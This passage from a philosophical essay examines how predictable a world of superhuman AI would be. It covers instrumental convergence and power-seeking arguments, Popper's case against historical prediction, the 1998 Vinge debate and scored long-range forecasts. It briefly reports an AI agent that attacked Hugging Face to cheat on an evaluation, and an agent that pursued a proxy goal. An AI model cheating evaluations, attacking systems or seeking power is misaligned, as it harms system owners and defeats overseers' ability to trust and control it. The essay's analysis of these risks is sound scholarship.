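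A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that even a thermostat's results can be predicted without predicting its actions. We can predict that a room will stay at about 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the thermostat keeps correcting the temperature towards a known target and the heating is powerful enough to reach it. Intelligence makes it possible to reach harder targets, but an observer still has to know the target to predict the result.

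Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Modern AI systems acquire their goals in training, so people have to infer them from behaviour and can get them wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. The agent also developed the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Where keys are scarce, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other.

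An observer also needs to know what the agent can affect. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. An observer couldn't be as confident about an agent with access to the internet. The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to cheat on an evaluation. A forecast that it would pursue a high score would have been correct, but would have missed the attack. Yampolskiy argues more generally that there are countless ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe.

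### Checking an answer that nobody foresaw

People can sometimes check a superhuman result that they could never have predicted. By July 2026, work with Anthropic's AI model Fable had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions.

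A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the determinant, which takes only routine algebra, and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. No other map can then reverse it, because the result could have come from either point. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

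Anyone who had written down this counterexample in advance would have discovered it, which is close to the philosopher Karl Popper's argument against predicting future knowledge. But mathematicians could say beforehand what conditions any counterexample would have to meet, and they didn't need superhuman ability to see that this one met them. So people can sometimes judge an agent's decision afterwards even when they couldn't have foreseen it.

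This helps a forecaster only where a quick and complete test exists. There is no such test for a plan to reorganise an economy, because the harm may lie in something nobody thought to examine. *Unpredictability of AI* quotes Arbital's description of a stronger kind of superiority, in which an agent uses facts we don't know in strategies we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. Someone in the tenth century who saw the plans for a radio transmitter couldn't have told whether it would work. The engineers who designed it had the same kind of brain as that person, so knowledge alone can produce such a gap.

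### Limits that hold whatever the agent wants

Physics constrains what an agent can do even if nobody knows its goals. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought predictions about a world with dominant AI might be much less reliable than before, but that the laws of physics could still rule out some possibilities. For example, even a very intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because chemical reactions don't change the nuclei of atoms.

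The agent's own foresight also has limits. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the disks on the table. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, which turns an uncertainty the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. A superhuman player might control the ball better than any person, but it couldn't predict the path of a free ball through 20 bounces. We can predict this failure without knowing anything about the player's goals.

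These predictions assume that we have the relevant physics right. Earlier generations made mistakes about what was possible, so a forecaster should trust limits that have survived many tests, such as the speed of light, more than the limits of current engineering.

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's idea, Bostrom objected that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to try to influence the transition, and he offered some predictions of his own. The boldest was that a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Whether it would do so depends on its goals, but it could not expand faster than light. The volume of a sphere that expands at a steady speed is proportional to t³, where t is the time in years since the expansion began. If matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows by a fraction 3/t per year,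 or 3 per cent after a century and 0.3 per cent after a thousand years. Exponential growth in the use of matter must therefore end eventually, whatever the superintelligence's goals.

Bostrom's second prediction was that economic reasoning would explain some of the behaviour of independent, competing agents. An agent that uses twice as much energy as its rivals to do the same work will have less left for expansion, so agents that waste less will probably end up with most of the resources. This holds for agents with many different goals, but only if competition lasts, and Bostrom suspected that a single agent might dominate.

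Bostrom also thought that forecasters might narrow down the goals. People will build the first superintelligence, so its values may come from the fairly small set that influential people hold at the time. An agent with any of these values would try to bring about a world that contains as much as possible of what it values. This assumes that the builders instil the values they intend, and the agent that collected keys shows how they might fail. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the dominant value might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would maximise it.

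Vinge compared people faced with superhuman minds to goldfish faced with people. In the same debate, the programmer Hal Finney replied to a similar comparison by considering how well insects predict us. Butterflies flee large animals, including people, some of whom would try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live successfully off human beings. None of these insects understands human society, but their instincts work as a simple model of the human behaviour that matters to them.

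Finney's remark shows that a creature can make useful predictions about a far more capable one. But natural selection had many generations to fit insects' instincts to large animals, and those instincts fail when people do something new, such as spraying an insecticide. We have had very little practice with superhuman machines. Unlike insects, though, we can reason about situations we have never met. Hanson similarly thought that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they can't handle abstract ideas at all.

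### Do most goals lead to the same means?

Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) proposed a way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goals. Their idea, now called instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for almost any end. An agent that no longer exists can't work towards its goal, so most agents have a reason to survive. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. An example on Arbital is a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

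The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow with many aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources will delay the delivery. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal.

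To find out what we could predict about an agent with unknown goals, Gallow draws its desires at random. Each way the world could turn out, W, gets a number D(W) for how much the agent wants it. These numbers are independent of one another, have the same average and are spread symmetrically around it. The agent chooses the action A with the highest value of

Σ D(W) P_A(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. Gallow proves that for any two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If its only options are to seize a power station or to leave it alone, this model gives even odds.

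When the agent has more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the value of A has a standard deviation of

σ √(Σ P_A(W)²).

The standard deviation of an action's expected value is σ if the action has a certain result, and σ/2 if it leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. An action whose value varies more widely is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In a choice between one action with a certain result and two that each have four equally likely results, the first is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent.

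The second bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose an agent can have only one of ten prizes, and can either take the first or wait to choose from the other nine. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so there is a 90 per cent chance that it will wait.

The third bias is towards an agent keeping its current desires. In Gallow's example, an agent that keeps its desires can choose either of two prizes, whereas new desires would commit it to one of them. There are therefore three possible outcomes, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them. If each is equally likely to be the one it wants most now, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Some philosophers reject the usual argument for this tendency. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to any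 goal it still has.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even the preference for more choices can work against survival. For example, an agent might be able to take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it may well be more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

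### How the defenders reply

Critics of Gallow's argument reply that complete plans can be equally likely to be best without each possible first step being equally likely. If ten plans are equally likely to be best and nine of them begin with acquiring tools, there is a 90 per cent chance that the best plan begins that way. Gallow can accept this, since the example of the ten prizes works the same way. The disagreement is then about how many of the good plans in real situations begin with gathering resources, which we can't settle without describing the situations.

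Critics also object to the assumption that desires for different worlds are independent. An agent that wants a world with a million paperclips will probably also want one with a million and one. Gallow responds by asking which distribution they would use instead. The question is fair because "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone says how to count goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney defends part of the thesis with weaker assumptions. His distribution of goals doesn't favour any outcome over another, leaves every pattern of preferences possible and gives no probability to agents that are indifferent to everything. He treats power as the range of results, including gambles, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if it makes available everything the other does and more. If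 the option extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will give something up or take some risk to get it. Survival and free information are useful on this account, at least in idealised cases.

Real choices rarely have this form, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney therefore tries a looser definition, under which an agent can gain power overall while losing some abilities. But agents aren't always more likely to choose the option that gives them more power in this sense. Suppose the first option gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second lets the agent choose between two gambles on the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option offers more choice, but only an agent that prefers outcome 2 to outcome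 1 has a reason to take it, and that agent would have taken it with just the first gamble. An agent is therefore still equally likely to choose either option.

Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can rank all of an agent's options without some knowledge of its goals. He thinks the prediction that agents will seek power works better for those with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome could satisfy almost any goal, so very few goals would give an agent a reason to refuse such power if it were easy to get.

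Thorstad asks how far an agent would go to gain power. Money would help him with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Anyone predicting that machines will disempower humanity would have to show that they will seek power to that degree and won't have other goals that hold them back. He thinks the leading arguments don't show this. As evidence that such goals are possible, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. Its answer to an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act, but Thorstad is right to distinguish sharply between seeking some power and seeking total power.

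### Goals that are partly known

If we don't know an agent's goals at all, we can be confident about physical limits but only moderately confident about its behaviour. The best prediction is probably that it will keep its options open. But Gallow also shows that if an agent with random desires makes a single choice between n actions, it has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of picking any given one. With three actions, each has at least a 25 per cent chance, so we can't rule any of them out.

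Complete ignorance of a system's goals will be rare, because developers choose how to train their systems and can observe what the systems do. Suppose we are 90 per cent sure that an agent is pursuing some result, which won't happen unless the agent brings it about. If the agent would have a 60 per cent chance of success when pursuing it, the result has a probability of 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. If greater intelligence raises that chance of success to 99 per cent, the probability becomes about 89 per cent. In this example, greater ability makes the result easier to predict, but raising the probability above 90 per cent would require better evidence about what the agent is trying to do.

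## Is it coherent to say that nothing can be known about what follows?

If a forecaster can infer something about a world of superhuman machines from physical limits and partly known goals, the strong unpredictability claim is false. Some people have defended it anyway, and some of their critics have thought it incoherent. Both sides argued their case on the Extropians email list in 1998, starting in July, two months before the debate Hanson organised around Vinge's idea.

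### Hanson's six questions

Dan Clemmensen, a member of the list, wrote that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action by a superintelligence. Hanson (1998), in an email thread headed *Re: The Singularity*, replied that this seemed "clearly false" if taken literally. He asked another member, Eugene Leitl, whether forecasts about 2098 made in 1998 would be no more accurate on average than those made in 1898. Leitl answered, "Essentially, yes." He thought that if 2098 came after the singularity, a forecaster could safely exclude only what was physically impossible.

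Hanson objected that a forecaster only needs to give what actually happens a higher probability than a rival does, and doesn't need to exclude anything. He listed six things that he and an ancestor in 1898 could both have had expectations about: how many human descendants the ancestor would have in 2098, their median mass, their median age at death, how many children they would have, how far away they would live, and their most common religion.

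Suppose the ancestor gives a 1 per cent chance that the median age at death will be over 100, and Hanson gives 40 per cent. If it is over 100, Hanson's Brier score is 0.36 and the ancestor's is 0.98, where lower is better. If it isn't, Hanson's is 0.16 and the ancestor's is 0.0001. By his own probabilities, Hanson should expect the better score, 0.24 against about 0.39, even though he is much less certain.

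Because this calculation uses Hanson's own beliefs, it shows only that he should expect to win. A century of misleading information could have made his forecasts worse, which is why he added the condition that he was rational. But someone who agrees with Leitl has to think that nothing people learned between 1898 and 1998 helps predict 2098.

Clemmensen soon conceded part of this, because better physics lets us rule out more than people could in 1898. He still thought Hanson deserved little credit. He suggested that a superintelligence that admired Mark Twain might bring about Twain's vision of the future, and Twain would then have been right for the wrong reason. That could happen, but any single forecast can turn out right or wrong by luck.

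Leitl answered the six questions by questioning their terms. He wrote that the number of descendants could be anything from zero to some absurdly high figure, if "number" and "human" still meant anything, and he asked what "death", "distance" and "religion" would be. He admitted that he was being deliberately unhelpful. But he also wrote that people would certainly have molecular circuitry by 2098, then asked, "Urgh. Was this a forecast?"

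Leitl also thought that posthuman "gods" were incomprehensible by definition, since a being whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson replied that there is a vast region between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible, and asked why, given that definition, anyone should believe there will ever be gods. Leitl's definition excludes any machine we can partly predict from being a god, but it can't make a real machine unpredictable.

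### Vinge's concession

Hanson writes in his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed from 6 to 20 September.

The strong claim means that nobody can find out anything more about the later world beforehand, which is why Bostrom objected that it leaves us no reason to try to influence the transition. To compare two actions by their effects on the later world, one works out

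Σ P(W | A) V(W)

for each action A, where W is a way the world could turn out, V(W) is how good it would be and P(W | A) is its probability if we do A. If we have no idea how our actions affect W, nothing favours one action over another. Careful safety research and complete recklessness are then equally reasonable, as far as the later world is concerned.

This doesn't refute the strong claim, since we might be in that position. But few people who state the claim accept the consequence. Leitl called long-range forecasts dangerous because they give people a mirage of control. If nothing can be known about the later world, he can't know that relying on them would make it any worse. His warning makes more sense as a version of the weak claim, that such forecasts are less reliable than they look.

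Vinge didn't accept the consequence either. He wrote that if the transition is slow, speculating about superhumans is "a matter of life and death". He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's claim that a mind with human-level understanding could grasp higher minds at least in general terms. He still intuitively favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a view like Hanson's more and more plausible. He said it was "fairly imaginable" that a superhuman's conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but that its unconscious processes would give it extraordinarily good intuition.

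He explained in the debate that even his metaphor stood only for a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated one, which someone might find.

The claim he went on defending, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", differs from the strong claim because people can predict things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from an 18-year cycle without knowing what caused them. Bostrom made a similar distinction in the debate. He thought we might know in the abstract what superhumans will do and still be unable to imagine what their lives would be like.

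By 7 September, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". The main remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants' world in a billion years is very hard to envision. Vinge thought that an equally unfamiliar world might arrive within a few years of the first superhuman machines. On this reading, our ignorance about what follows the singularity is the same kind we already have about the very distant future.

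### Does the claim refute itself?

The claim that nothing can be predicted about the world after the transition sounds like a prediction about that world. If it is, the claim contradicts itself.

A careful defender can avoid this contradiction by treating the strong claim as a statement about what people before the transition can know. "Nobody knows what is in the box" is a similar statement, because it describes people's knowledge and not the contents of the box.

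We can check that a box is shut, and so that we can't see into it, without knowing what is inside. The usual reasons for the strong claim, that nothing can be known about what follows the singularity, are different because they describe the later world. They are that superhuman minds will be in charge, that these minds will differ from us as much as we differ from goldfish, and that change will be extremely fast. These reasons can support the claim only if we know something about that world. Clemmensen excused the people of 1898 for believing that human culture would last until 2098, but wrote that we have no such excuse, so he evidently held a view about 2098 himself.

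Besides these few facts, we can know other things about the first second after the transition. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, which is less than the distance to the Moon, so no machine on Earth could yet have affected it. Mount Everest would almost certainly still be standing. Even if everything then changed within 100 hours, as Vinge thought possible, we would lose our knowledge of the world gradually over those hours. The claim that nothing else can be known therefore has to be about some later time, and its defenders would have to say how much later.

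Another way to save the claim is to restrict it to details. "Nothing detailed can be predicted after the transition" is not itself a detailed prediction, so it doesn't refute itself, and it may well be true. But nobody in 1900 could have predicted the details of life in 2000 either, such as what an ordinary working day would be like. To make the transition special, a defender would have to add the weak claim, that the transition makes more details unpredictable than an ordinary century does, or makes them unpredictable sooner.

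### There is no neutral forecast

Testing the strong claim by scoring forecasts requires a forecast that represents complete ignorance. The usual candidate gives every possibility the same probability, and Clemmensen wrote of "our uniform probability distribution" over the futures that physics allows. A day earlier, though, Hanson had quoted Clemmensen's view that nobody could assign probabilities to them at all. Nielsen relied on a similar idea to the uniform distribution in the September debate. He said that an event can be predictable without being certain, and that prediction only requires giving different futures unequal probabilities. For example, before the 1996 US presidential election, people could be fairly confident that Clinton would beat Dole.

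But equal probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing has to answer Hanson's first question, about how many descendants an ancestor will have in 2098. The table shows three ways to divide the answers, the probability of no descendants under each, and the resulting Brier score if there are none.

| Possible answers | Probability of none | Score if there are none |
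|---|---|---|
| None; some | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| None; some, all on Earth; some, not all on Earth | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| None; 1 to 10; 11 to 100; more than 100 | 1/4 | 0.56 |

Someone who had said 40 per cent would score 0.36 if there were none. That is worse than the score for ignorance under the first division and better than the score under the other two. Each division also commits the forecaster to an opinion. The last implies a 75 per cent chance that the family survives, which is a substantial claim about the world of 2098.

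The same problem arises with dates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was asked when somebody would settle P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. He replied, in *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, that he was unsure even of the approximate logarithm of the number of years: "decades, centuries, millennia, who knows?" Suppose we know only that the answer will come between 10 and 1,000 years from now. If every year is equally likely, the chance of an answer within 100 years is 90/990, or about 9 per cent. If the logarithm of the number of years is equally likely to take any value in the range, the chance is 50 per cent.

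We give the faces of a fair die equal probabilities because we know the die is symmetrical. If we knew of a similar symmetry among the possible futures after a transition, we would have a reason to treat them equally, but we would also know something about those futures.

A defender could instead refuse to give any probabilities. This avoids choosing a division, but it leaves no forecast of ignorance to compare others with, so the strong claim no longer implies anything about scores. (How to act without probabilities is a separate problem.)

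### Popper's argument

The best-known general argument against predicting history comes from Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the view that social science can discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out his reasoning, which is roughly as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
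2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Popper defends the second step by arguing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that if we could predict future knowledge, we would already have it, so it wouldn't be future knowledge. Someone in 1957 with a clear idea of how the internet works would already have made the discovery.

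The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre applied the argument to new concepts in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined someone in the Stone Age predicting the invention of the wheel. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the person describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. That description is itself the invention of the wheel, so nobody can invent it in the future. MacIntyre concluded that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, because stating the prediction already requires the concept.

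In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2008) proved a more formal limit. Any device that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, including a computer or a scientist, has at least one question that it can't answer correctly, such as "Will your answer to this question be no?" Two devices that can be set up independently also can't always predict each other. If the first is asked whether the second will say yes, and the second is asked whether the first will say no, they can't both be right, because their answers would have to be both the same and different. The proof doesn't depend on any particular laws of physics, so it applies to superhuman machines too. But it rules out only a device that is right about everything, so a device that gets such questions wrong could still forecast the price of wheat.

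The third step of Popper's argument also needs care, because unforeseeable knowledge makes history unpredictable only where, and as far as, it influences history. The journalist Samuel Brittan, quoted on Routledge's page for the book, thought it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology". Popper was more cautious. He wrote in his preface that the argument doesn't rule out every kind of social prediction and leaves room for predictions about what will happen under given conditions.

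In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone uses Popper's argument against people who forecast the singularity. He accepts that their ideas may matter for our future, and objects only when they present exponential curves as scientific laws of history. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's dates. But Popper's argument doesn't support the claim that prediction ends at the singularity either, because it applies equally at every date. In 1900 nobody could have written down the discoveries of 1905. If that makes the future unknowable, then it has always been unknowable, with or without superhuman machines.

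Hanson had pressed Leitl on the same point. The further ahead a time is, the harder it is to predict, whatever the date of the forecast. To claim more than this, one has to argue that there is a special time S, and that predicting times after S from before it is harder than the distance alone would make it. Hanson saw no sign of such a time. He argued that our knowledge of 2098 improves gradually, and that people who understand banking or art today already know things that are relevant to banking or art after a singularity.

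One possible extra premise is that discoveries will come much faster after S. Suppose that discoveries capable of overturning a certain forecast arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. The chance that the forecast survives for t years is then

e^(−rt).

If r is 0.02, the forecast has an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ten years. If the transition comes at that point and multiplies the rate by ten, the chance falls to 67 per cent one year after the transition and 11 per cent ten years after it. Without the transition, the fall from 82 to 67 per cent would have taken ten years instead of one. The curve becomes steeper at S but does not drop abruptly, so in this model the extra premise supports only the weak claim.

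### What people could foresee about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

An obvious reply to Popper is that people can foresee that a discovery will come without foreseeing its content. A recent discovery in computer science shows how far such foresight extends.

The 3-SAT problem asks whether n switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. There are 2ⁿ possible settings, so checking them all soon becomes impossible as n grows. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which no method can avoid exponential growth in running time. More exactly, there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time.

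In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved that this is false. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a less important factor, the new algorithm takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.97 for a million switches and 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches.

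Some people had foreseen that machines would make discoveries like this. At a mathematics conference in January 2025, Lev Reyzin warned on a slide that proofs are amenable to chess techniques and that "Our days are numbered", as Fortnow reported in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). The warning had no date. Fortnow had written in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves in less than five years.

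People could also put a probability on the result, because the question had been clear since 1999. In a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow reports that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave a 20 per cent chance that P equals NP, which Fortnow thought nearly 20 points too high. If P did equal NP, there would be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be false. To be consistent, Williams therefore had to give at least a 20 per cent chance that the hypothesis was false, and he could do so without knowing anything about the algorithm. His Brier score for that outcome is 0.64 or better, compared with 0.98 for someone who had said 1 per cent.

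Timing was harder to predict. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the unique games conjecture and a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI proved the first and refuted the second within a month. It is unclear whether ten years counts as the near future.

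By early October 2026 a forecaster also had a base rate. OpenAI had just released solutions to 372 major open problems. According to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), these were under 10 per cent of the problems the company had given its AI. Anyone who read this could expect other famous problems to be solved soon without knowing which. By November, Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next, but still believed that it wouldn't settle P versus NP on its own. He repeated this in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), written in December after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The two positions are consistent, because a forecaster can think a particular result unlikely without knowing which result will come next.

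Popper was right about the algorithm, as he would have been about the Jacobian counterexample. The consequences of the discovery also depend on its details. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version in OpenAI's paper tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such an input. A forecaster who had foreseen the refutation but not these details might have expected it to transform chip design and scheduling, which depend on problems of this kind. So far the usual methods are still the best in practice, as a forecaster who hadn't foreseen the refutation could have assumed.

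The refutation is also a small test of Vinge's claim that progress would become less understandable. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, and he, Paturi and Williams helped produce a clearer one before the release. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), on a site that labels it as mainly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". Experts quite quickly clarified much of a discovery that was hard to understand at first, but they might not be able to simplify every such idea.

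The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a favourable case for forecasters because people had the concepts they needed to state the question. MacIntyre's argument is about discoveries for which people lack the concepts. Even then, a forecaster can often ask about a discovery's effects. Someone in 1750 had no concept of an electric telegraph, but could have given a probability that news would cross the Atlantic in less than a day by 1900. Most of Hanson's six questions are of this kind. A forecaster can estimate how long people will live in 2098 without describing the medicine that will keep them alive.

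## How have forecasts fared over long periods and through abrupt change?

Nobody can score answers to Hanson's six questions until 2098, but some forecasts have already been scored after 10 or even 25 years. Those results help to show whether accuracy fades gradually, with forecasts for each later year slightly worse than those for the year before, or mostly holds up until a transition and then drops quickly.

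### Few long-range forecasts have scores

People have made long-range forecasts for centuries, but very few are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites, for example, a 1980 forecast that world population would grow by 55 per cent between 1975 and 2000, to 6.35 billion. It grew by about 50 per cent, to roughly 6.1 billion. The forecast was correct to within 5 per cent but not to within 2 per cent, and it specified neither a margin of error nor a probability. Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if the agency that measured the quantity no longer does so reliably.

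The best-known attempt to do better is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. According to Collins's *21 Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government keeping, losing or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10.

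In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts did little better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation when forecasting changes in leadership, policy and the economy. People often cite the book as proof that experts forecast no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock denies that it shows this. Its main questions didn't reach beyond three to five years, so it didn't show that forecasting is futile past that point.

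### Political forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked small groups some longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 all the forecasts for up to 25 years ahead could be checked. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

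In 1988, 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people, 11 of them nuclear specialists, answered similar questions. This second group also forecast 40 possible border changes or secessions, and nine of its members were specialists in that subject.

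The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is a forecaster who always predicts the true frequency of change for that period. This baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Subject and years ahead | Cases that changed | Baseline | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
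| Nuclear status, 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecast scores get worse over longer periods, but so does the baseline's score, because more things have changed by then. Relative to the baseline, the specialists' nuclear forecasts had a skill of about two thirds at 10 years and about one half at 25. Only one of the 42 nuclear cases changed within five years, so the five-year result is not very informative. Forecasts of borders had a skill of about a third at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

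Nuclear status stayed much more predictable than borders. Specialists had given an average probability of 72 per cent to candidates that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9 per cent to those that didn't. For border changes, the averages were 37 per cent for those that happened and 14 per cent for those that didn't. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan carried out nuclear tests the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

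Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to imitate the nuclear specialists: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, and whether other countries could reassure or pressure it into stopping. Answering these questions does not require predicting the course of world politics.

The evidence is thin, however. The nuclear results depend on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries that changed status. The researchers also scored forecasts at just three time horizons, so a sudden loss of skill in year 15, for example, would look the same in the table as a slow decline between years 10 and 25.

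Some of the error at long range came from arithmetic. If an event has probability f in one period, and the periods are independent, its probability over n periods is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 10 per cent chance in five years should therefore become about 41 per cent in 25 years. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 per cent or more raised it by less than this formula requires, and the nuclear specialists came closest. People would make this error even if events were no harder to foresee at 25 years than at five.

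### AI moved faster than forecasters expected

The accuracy of forecasts about slow-changing subjects is a poor guide to their accuracy about fast-changing ones, and AI has been among the fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in the threats or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and had an incentive to be accurate and to argue persuasively.

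By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had given to the progress AI made.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
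| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models raised all four scores together, so it is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the speed of AI, and that the specialists' mistake was smaller. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' figures about 1 in 500.

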